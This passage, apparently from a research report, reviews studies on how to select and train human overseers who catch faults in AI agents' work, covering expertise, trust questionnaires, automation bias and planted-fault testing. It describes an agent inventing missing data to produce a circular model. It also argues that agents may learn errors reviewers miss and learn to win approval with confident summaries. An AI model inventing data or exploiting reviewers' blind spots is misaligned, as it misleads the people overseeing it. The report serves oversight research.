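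A model also judged from the transcript whether the user had succeeded. A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged that they had and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions counted as troubled if they showed clear evidence of a problem, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

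| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up without any code, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and adjust for whether the user worked in software. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group.

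On this evidence, an employer might hire someone with a working knowledge of the subject rather than insist on a leading specialist or a programmer. But two problems limit how far these figures apply to choosing overseers.

The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a session that ended well may have made its user look more knowledgeable. Claude also judged expertise partly by how precisely the user gave directions, which can mislead. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, novices wrote longer questions with more jargon than experts did, probably because they often copied the wording of the exam, and their questions received higher expertise ratings. An employer would also need to know a person's expertise before the session. Occupation is the information in these data closest to what a CV would show, and it made only a small difference.

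The second problem is that success doesn't measure how well users catch faults. Passing tests counted as hard evidence of success, but every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed its automated checks. A user who accepted one of those programs and thanked the agent could have counted as a verified success. Experts may also succeed more often because they give better instructions, which leave fewer mistakes to find. That is an advantage in steering, but it doesn't show that experts are better at monitoring or auditing.

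Overseers may also leave some faults for other people to deal with after the session ends. Asdaque, Haider and Malik (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, analysed 22,953 proposed code changes from 1,719 people who program with AI agents. They concluded that less experienced developers focus on generating more code and leave more of the checking to reviewers. A company that judged these developers by how much code they produce could mistake them for good overseers.

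### Understanding the work or finishing it

An overseer with the right knowledge still has to apply it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study funded by Microsoft, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a program that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't include who had actually left, as the instructions stated.

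In trial runs, the agent filled this gap by inventing the missing information from the same measures it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone with few meetings a leaver, and then uses the number of meetings to predict who will leave. The program will be right nearly every time without having predicted any real departures. Of the 15 people who ended up with a working model, 11 had a circular one, and none of them noticed. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists.

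Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their own reports of their data-science skills. On questions about the work they had just done, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which measures their model used, compared with one of ten novices. (The others hadn't reached that stage.)

However, three of the eight experts scored zero. They knew enough data science to check the agent's work, but they delegated heavily and looked at little of what it did. One gave the whole job to three further agents, ignored their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

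Participants who were more closely involved finished less of the task. Only two experts produced a complete program with example results, compared with six novices. The seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 with usable scores. The short deadline probably made this trade-off between understanding and progress look worse than it would be at work, since the company had previously given job applicants several days for the same task.

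Trust in AI was more closely related to how people felt about the work than to how well they did it. Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with higher ratings were more confident in the result (a correlation of .68), more engaged (.62) and more satisfied with using AI (.53), but their work was neither more complete nor more valid. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on quality.

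Participants also predicted poorly how closely they would supervise the agent. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had predicted, and none was more involved. Understanding correlated .73 with their actual involvement, which two researchers rated from the recordings, but had little connection with their predictions. Some participants said they work differently on familiar tasks. Even so, an employer will learn more by watching candidates supervise an agent than by asking them how carefully they do it.

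### When agents know more than their overseers

Experts can catch some mistakes because they know the right answer. This advantage lasts only as long as they know things the agent doesn't. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. That result seemed to show that humans can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

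Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. A person and a model that know different things can do well this way even if the person can't judge the model's arguments at all. The explanation would fit the finding that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who were wrong, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap.

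The evidence is indirect, because harder questions would also lead people to ask more and get more answers wrong. Reading-comprehension questions showed no such pattern. But new experiments by the same researchers support the idea that knowledge made the difference. They used questions on subjects most participants knew very little about (law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban) and told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

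In the first experiment, 192 people got 55% of answers right on their own and 71% after talking to a model, which was right 75% of the time. In the second, 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They averaged about 74%, and the model again scored 75%. Research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

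Professional experience in law or medicine didn't significantly predict performance in the second experiment, but this was a weak test of expertise. Only 10 people in the study had legal experience and 16 had medical experience. The analysis also tested for a benefit across all the questions, so questions about surgery and Lojban would have diluted a lawyer's advantage in contract law.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied at least twice as much as those of the people who saw the answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answer may hide differences in ability by pulling everyone's scores towards the AI's. An employer that wants to know what candidates can work out for themselves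 should have them answer before they see the agent's work.

Better agents could reduce the value of expertise. Suppose an expert knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and accepts the agent's answers to the rest. If the agent makes 25 mistakes spread evenly across the questions, the expert catches ten. If a better agent makes only five, also spread evenly, the expert catches two, which is again 40% of the mistakes. But if the better agent has learned everything the expert knows, all five of its mistakes will be among the other 60 questions, and the expert will catch none.

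*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect mistakes that are harder to catch. Developers train agents partly on human judgments. If the people making those judgments overlook some type of error, the agent can learn to make it, and later reviewers are likely to overlook it too. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so experience of checking people's work may be a poor guide. These arguments are about future systems, and the paper says that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

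Overseers can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the answer. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking several questions, or both. Overseers would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model. Checks such as whether the charge and refund are equal should remain useful for longer, because they depend on what a correct result must look like, not on errors in the agent's explanation.

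Knowledge of the organisation may also keep its value longer than textbook knowledge. An agent can learn accounting from public sources, but someone has to tell it which exceptions a particular client has agreed to. In Anthropic's data, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, which suggests people still supply much of the purpose and context.

Anthropic notes that if expertise came to make less difference, this would suggest that models were beginning to supply the judgment that users now bring. An employer can watch for the same change among its own overseers. Each time it adopts a new model, it can mix some of that model's real mistakes with sound work and check whether experts catch more of the mistakes than other staff do. If they don't, the employer is paying for knowledge that no longer helps it find mistakes.

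## Trust in automation, thinking style and perspective-taking

Some overseers know enough to catch a fault but don't look for one. The data-science experts in the study by Ma and colleagues, for example, delegated heavily. An employer would like to know in advance who will check an agent's work rather than defer to it. Psychologists have written questionnaires that might help, in which people rate how far they agree with a series of statements.

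| Questionnaire | A typical statement, paraphrased | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential, 1993 version | Paying in money at a cash machine feels safer than handing it to a teller | Trust in particular machines |
| Complacency potential, 2019 version | Watching automation closely takes time from more interesting things | Reluctance to monitor |
| Propensity to trust machines | I trust a machine until it gives me a reason not to | General trust |
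| Decision style: vigilance | I think about the best way to carry out a decision | Careful decision-making |
| Decision style: buckpassing | I would rather let better-informed people decide | Leaving decisions to others |
| Need for cognition | I prefer complicated problems to simple ones | Enjoyment of hard thinking |

### Complacency questionnaires and missed failures

Singh and colleagues published the first of these questionnaires in 1993 to measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Most of its statements are about whether familiar machines are reliable. But someone can think a hospital scanner is reliable and still check its results, so the score may reflect trust more than monitoring.

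*Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* compared complacency-potential scores with the share of automation failures that people detected. Among people with high scores, the correlation was −.42, so those with higher scores tended to detect fewer failures. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. A correlation of −.42 would be impressive for a questionnaire, but this one applies only to the high scorers. If it is real, an employer could use the questionnaire to reject the most complacent applicants but not to rank the rest. It could also be a fluke, since looking for correlations in parts of a sample gives researchers several chances to find one.

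The 2019 version drops the references to particular machines and asks what people do when they are busy, because complacency mostly appears when other work competes for attention. Its ten statements measure willingness to hand work to automation and reluctance to monitor it, two attitudes that are nearly unrelated. In an online survey of 475 people, those more reluctant to monitor said they would check less often in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car (a correlation of −.38). The correlation between checking and general trust in machines was only −.15, and the correlation between checking and scores on the 1993 questionnaire was close to zero.

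The survey's respondents did not monitor any automation. Someone who says watching automation is a waste of time will naturally also say they wouldn't watch it much, so the −.38 is mostly evidence that people answer consistently. It doesn't show that the newer questionnaire predicts missed faults.

### Who overrides an AI that is wrong?

Experiments with deliberately wrong AI answers come closer to oversight. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

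In the first of three experiments, the 121 people who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. The 238 who had the assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and got a wrong answer, they overrode it only 20% of the time.

Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI, fluid intelligence and need for cognition. People one standard deviation higher in trust had about a third the odds of solving a puzzle when the assistant was set to be wrong. People one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had roughly double the odds, and the increase was almost as large for the same difference in need for cognition.

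These associations are strong, but participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so those who had just accepted several confident answers may have reported more trust because of it. An employer would have to measure trust before the work begins, and the association might then be weaker.

Trust may also mainly affect the decision threshold. In the second experiment, people with more trust were more likely to follow the assistant in general, while fluid intelligence made no difference to this. In the first, more intelligent people were much less likely to follow wrong answers. This fits the idea that trust makes people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and intelligence helps them tell the two apart. If so, distrustful overseers would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. An employer could try to get the same effect more cheaply by telling its existing overseers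 to be more cautious.

People who scored higher on need for cognition consulted the assistant less, but once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Much of their advantage may have come from solving the puzzles without it. Overseers can't avoid an agent's output in this way, because their job is to review it.

Earlier evidence is more favourable. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking, made better use of information from an AI. They also benefited more from cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, for example by having them answer first. An employer that uses cognitive forcing might gain a little from selecting such people, but Shaw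 and Nave's results suggest that testing reasoning should come first.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right overrode 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. Everyone in both groups had passed the same recruitment process, so these working conditions alone doubled the rate.

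### Careful decision-makers

*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people usually make decisions affects how they use an AI. In the study, 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could answer at once, look at a verdict from ChatGPT, or look at the verdict and then an explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong.

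The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about decision styles, in which "vigilance" means careful decision-making, not the ability to keep watching for rare signals. Among people who chose to open an explanation, each additional point on the 12-point vigilance scale was associated with spending 0.53 more seconds on it. A person one standard deviation above average in vigilance therefore spent about 1.2 seconds longer than the average of 14 seconds.

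Participants judged 70% of the statements correctly on average, and accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles. Reading time only measures effort, like the activity logs discussed earlier, and an explanation of a wrong verdict can mislead even careful readers.

Buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, had somewhat clearer effects on behaviour. High scorers looked at ChatGPT's verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for low scorers, and spent less time on the explanations. But their accuracy was only slightly lower, at 68% compared with 71%. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

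Looking at a wrong verdict mattered far more for people's accuracy than their decision style did. Mei and colleagues found that participants were right 23% of the time when they had looked at a wrong verdict and 57% when they hadn't. The wrong verdict probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people may have looked mostly when they were unsure. Still, where the work allows it, employers have good reason to have overseers form their own view before they see the agent's.

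In all these comparisons, differences in reliance may reflect skill rather than disposition, because a person who is better than the AI should rely on it less than a person who is worse. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that controls for skill. Participants look for a letter T among L's, first alone and then with an AI that indicates whether a T is present. The researchers match the AI's hits and false alarms to each person's own performance alone, so that nobody has a better reason than anyone else to follow it. They then test whether how often people follow the AI is related to their answers on trust, personality and need for cognition. The conference abstract gives the design but no results. Even a clear result would need a further test with rare targets, because half of these displays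 contain a T.

### Doing well with an AI and catching its faults

Questionnaires about trust and decision style mainly measure whether people tend to accept or resist an AI. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), instead asked who benefits most from working with one. They had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without an AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 23. People with less ability gained the most, although those with more ability still did best overall.

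To separate ability alone from ability with an AI, they used item response theory, a method that test developers use to compare people who have answered different questions. In its simplest form, each person has an ability and each question has a difficulty on the same scale:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with an AI (κ). A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If κ were just θ plus a fixed boost from the AI, a model with one ability per person would predict the answers as well as a model with two.

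*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the version with two abilities predicted answers better, by about five times the standard error of the difference. People who gained most on problems the AI could solve alone also tended to gain most on problems it couldn't (a correlation of .80). This is evidence that good users did more than copy the AI's answers, since copying would have helped only on problems the AI could solve.

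People who were better at perspective-taking, or theory of mind (the ability to infer what someone else knows and thinks), performed better with the AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people work out what the AI does and doesn't know and adapt what they tell it. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking, so a single test before hiring could capture only the stable part of this ability. For people with a perspective-taking score of zero, the estimated benefit of the AI was about nil, but the estimate is so imprecise that a sizeable benefit or harm remains possible.

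Judging people by how well they work with an AI is different from judging them by how well they catch its faults, because a person can get more right answers without rejecting any wrong ones. Suppose an AI normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. One user accepts every answer but explains the questions so well that the AI gets 90 right. Another asks in the ordinary way, corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers and keeps the right ones. The first user scores 90 and the second 88. But if both then audit work that an agent did on someone else's instructions, the first will catch none of the faults and the second about 40%.

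Perspective-taking is therefore most promising for steering, where the overseer has to notice what the instructions leave out. It might also help with auditing, because a person who realises that an agent never saw a client's email can guess which mistakes will follow. But Riedl and Weidmann's finding is about getting right answers, and an employer can't assume it also applies to finding faults.

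### Knowing how well one has done

An overseer who knows when their judgment is unreliable can take a second look or ask a colleague. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied whether people who use an AI have this self-knowledge. In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each question, rate their confidence in each answer, and then estimate how many they had got right.

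| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that ChatGPT alone scored 13.7 on average, slightly higher than the people using it. Most users rarely sent more than one message per question. In the first study, 59% of participants described trusting the AI heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

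The second study, with 452 people, offered extra pay for an accurate estimate and added a group without AI. This group overestimated its performance by as many questions as the ChatGPT group did. So the results show that people using an AI misjudge their performance, but not that the AI made them overestimate by more questions. The pattern of errors did differ with AI, however. Without AI, weaker performers usually overestimate themselves by more than stronger ones do, partly because they have less idea of how they are doing. Fernandes and colleagues found no sign of this extra uncertainty among weaker performers in the first study's ChatGPT group.

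AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works and how to use it critically, didn't help. People who rated their technical understanding higher scored no better and overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of .21). In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to side with experts before and after talking to an AI, and those with higher AI literacy relied on the AI somewhat more. Both associations are weak, and relying on an AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. But these results give employers no reason to favour applicants who describe themselves as knowledgeable about AI.

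People's confidence in an answer weakly predicted whether it was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Luck could explain why some people seemed much better at this than others. With about 13 right and 7 wrong answers per person, a standard formula gives a standard deviation between people of about .13 from luck alone, and the observed one was .11. An employer would need a much longer test to identify people who can tell when they are wrong.

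### What an employer could use

Participants in these studies had little reason to misdescribe themselves, but job applicants want to be hired. Anyone applying to oversee AI agents can guess that they should disagree with a statement that monitoring is a waste of time. Applicants may also share the best answers with each other, as with the FAA's biographical test.

As a rough calculation, suppose a fifth of applicants exaggerate enough to raise their scores by 1.5 standard deviations, and the employer hires the top 20%. If the exaggerators are otherwise like everyone else, they will get about 59% of the jobs. The expected gain from the questionnaire falls by only about a fifth, because some of the exaggerators would have been good anyway, but if every applicant gives the ideal answers, the scores contain no information. Overseers also have to report their own missed faults, so an employer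 should be reluctant to use a test that favours people who misdescribe themselves.

Questionnaires on trust, complacency, decision style and need for cognition are therefore poor hiring tests, even where their scores are associated with oversight performance. An employer could still give them to existing overseers for research, promise that the answers won't affect anyone's job, and compare the answers with how well each person catches faults planted as a test.

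For hiring, observing how candidates behave is better than asking them about it. A seeded-fault test already shows how readily a candidate defers to the system. Candidates may be more suspicious in a test than at work, but they can't raise their sensitivity to faults by claiming to be careful.

The same test can measure self-knowledge. After judging 100 outputs, candidates could choose 20 of their judgments for a colleague to recheck. Someone who made 30 mistakes would include six of them on average if they chose at random, and someone who knows when they are unsure should include more.

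To test perspective-taking for a steering job, an employer could give candidates a folder of emails and have them write instructions for an agent that hasn't read the emails. The employer would then count how many of the facts the agent needs are in the instructions. Candidates could practise for this test, but practising telling an agent what it needs to know would also make them better at the job.

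## Training overseers

People who practise writing instructions for a test also get better at writing them for real agents, so employers can teach some of what they would otherwise have to hire for. But training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling faulty work from sound work. Employers don't need a course to make people more suspicious, because they can just tell them to raise more alarms.

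### Meeting failures in practice

Most people learn that an automated system can fail by being warned about it. Researchers in Berlin tested whether it is better to let them see one fail. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that normally runs itself. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

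*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. People who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its later diagnoses more than people who had only been told that failures could occur. The training did not fully prevent people from following false diagnoses, and in each of the group's first three experiments, at least a fifth of participants followed one.

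An earlier report by the same team found that people who had encountered false diagnoses examined later diagnoses more carefully, but when the aid reported nothing wrong, they looked for problems no more than others did.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid does not report a fault. Their 23 engineering students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. All were warned that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

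| Failure of the aid in the test | Caught out: warned only | Caught out: warned and shown failures |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference between the groups at the first missed fault is too large to be due to chance, even with only about ten people in each group. It had disappeared by the second missed fault, probably because the warned group had learned from the first what the other group had learned in training. The main benefit of the training was therefore that people learned this in a simulation, where missing a fault harms nobody.

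Exposure to missed faults did not protect people from the false diagnosis. An overseer who has seen an agent invent a price may likewise not think to check whether the agent has exceeded its permissions. Training should therefore include every type of failure the employer knows about.

Reichenbach and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final false diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The gap is only seven people, so the true benefit could be much smaller. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference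 lasted throughout.

Neither experiment tested people again on a later day. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is too pessimistic if "prevent" means "reduce", but it is a fair reason not to rely on a single course.

A formula in Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, suggests why a warning might wear off. The theory has no data of its own yet, but its formula is a simple way to combine what people hear about a system with what they see:

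perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + outputs seen to be right) ÷ (κ + outputs seen)

Here κ is the weight the person gives the statement, measured in outputs. Suppose an employer says that an agent is right 90% of the time, and an overseer gives this as much weight as 20 outputs. After 200 outputs that all seem fine, the overseer will think the agent is right 99% of the time (218 ÷ 220). If the employer plants faults in four of the 200 and points them out afterwards, the overseer will put it at 97% (214 ÷ 220) and so expect three times as many errors.

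### Feedback on planted faults

Overseers can learn from planted faults only if someone tells them about the ones they missed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how little people learn from experience without feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

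When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for assistants that had always been right and 48% for those that had always been wrong. Participants who never learned the answers evidently couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones, and most users of AI agents work under similar conditions.

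The participants who received feedback had mainly learned whether to trust a particular assistant. Assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a falsehood, except with people who were already very confident in their own answer. Learning whether to trust an assistant has limited value for overseers, because a good agent is nearly always right and its record doesn't show which output is wrong.

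In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied 577 people who could use an AI to make diagrams. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

Feedback can also make people better at telling items apart. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts an AI had written. Those who received feedback were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who did not. Several people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and never found out it was bad. Nobody in the feedback group did this.

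Spotting AI writing is a different skill from spotting faults in an agent's work, so this is only indirect evidence that feedback on planted faults would help overseers.

Caruso and colleagues found that when faults are rare, feedback on every item can make people more reluctant to raise an alarm. An employer should therefore explain each planted fault soon after the overseer catches or misses it, as airports do with fictional threats, but should not confirm every sound output the overseer passes.

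### Knowledge of AI and practice at questioning it

Courses in AI literacy are easier to organise than planted faults, and many employers will start with them. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a minimal version, a text that took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. Nineteen Estonian school pupils read this text, and another 17 pupils read only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight mathematical puzzles for which ChatGPT had suggested answers, four of them wrong.

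| | General introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Pupils who read the text rejected slightly more wrong suggestions, but that could easily be chance. The increase in right suggestions they rejected was larger and statistically significant. If anything, the text made pupils more suspicious without helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The sample is small, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice. One of those texts warned specifically that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data.

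Longer courses don't fully prevent people from following wrong AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given unaltered recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

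More specific training teaches people where a particular model fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 exam questions, before and after teaching them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). An earlier study had taught people the same descriptions and found that this did not make their answers more accurate when they worked with the AI. Both results can be true, because someone may know that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer.

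Some of what participants learned made their predictions worse. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit. A course should therefore include cases that look like a known weakness but aren't examples of it.

As models improve, there may also be fewer error patterns to teach overseers. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so an overseer taught to expect errors on that type would have had no warning of the other 89%.

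The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which tested a two-hour practical workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed faulty AI answers, predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, and then revised it or asked a further question. Two days later they solved science problems unlike anything in the workshop, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information.

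Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for those who did not. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct. The skill therefore carried over to new tasks for at least two days. But the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

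The workshop mostly taught what overseers need to steer AI systems. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that training in prompting had similar but limited benefits. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI, both before and after the training. After training, the AI copied fewer of their mistakes and gave better advice, but mistakes in their first rankings still spread to its suggestions.

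### Taking over and knowing where to look

Pilots practise engine failures in simulators because they can't practise them safely with passengers on board. Overseers can similarly practise on a copy of the live system in which an agent goes wrong halfway through a task. The overseer has to stop the agent, work out what it has already changed, undo the damage and finish the job by hand.

Overseers may need such drills. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared aids that did different amounts of the operator's job, and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated one. An agent that plans, writes and tests a program does more of the job than that aid did.

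The Berlin experiments also suggest that a drill should begin with an ordinary run, so that trainees have to notice the agent's failure themselves. Everyone in the study by Bahner and colleagues had practised diagnosing faults by hand, but about three quarters of them followed the false diagnosis instead of using that skill. If an instructor announces the failure, trainees practise only the repair.

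Training overseers in where to look and how often could help them notice faults that an automated system misses. Experiencing such faults made the students check more often, even without a lesson on checking. In quiet periods, they opened about 19 readings a minute, a third more than the other students. What people looked at also mattered. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. An employer could give overseers a short list of evidence to check for each type of task, such as the user's original request and the list of deleted files.

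People can look at the right evidence and still miss what it shows. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 people followed the final false diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. It may help to have trainees state what they expect before they open each piece of evidence. For example, someone who has just said that two files should have changed is more likely to notice that nine did.

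General attention exercises seem less worthwhile. Fisk and Schneider's participants developed automatic detection through practice, but an agent's faults vary too much for overseers to do the same.

### How automation removes practice

Overseers can also lose skills after training because of the job itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. An organisation automates the routine work and keeps a person for the cases the machine can't handle, but the routine work was what kept the person skilled and familiar with the state of the system. The person then has to handle harder cases with less practice than before. Better automation makes the problem worse because the person practises even less often.

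Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve work that comes with a fluent, confident summary. If developers treat these approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents will produce more such summaries, which makes careful review even less likely.

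Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. The studies it draws on mostly concern people who use AI in their own work, and much of that evidence is about people who never acquired a skill rather than people who lost one. In one example that Trattner summarises, school pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than pupils who practised without one, although a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. In another, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

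A study of colonoscopy comes closer to Bainbridge's concern, because it reports a decline in unaided performance among doctors who already had the skill. The study did not use random assignment, so other changes in the doctors' work could explain some of the decline.

AI can also help people learn. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who trained in cancer diagnosis with an AI's help later did better on unaided cases than those who trained without it. According to the study, such training could also make people's mistakes more alike. That would be a problem for employers that rely on a second overseer to catch what the first one misses.

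Trattner's theory could reconcile these findings. According to the theory, people retain the skill of making a check mainly by making that check themselves, whatever prompted them to do so. If this is right, oversight would erode skill only when it is passive, as when an overseer reads an agent's summary and approves it. Comparing the agent's figures with the source data would count as practice.

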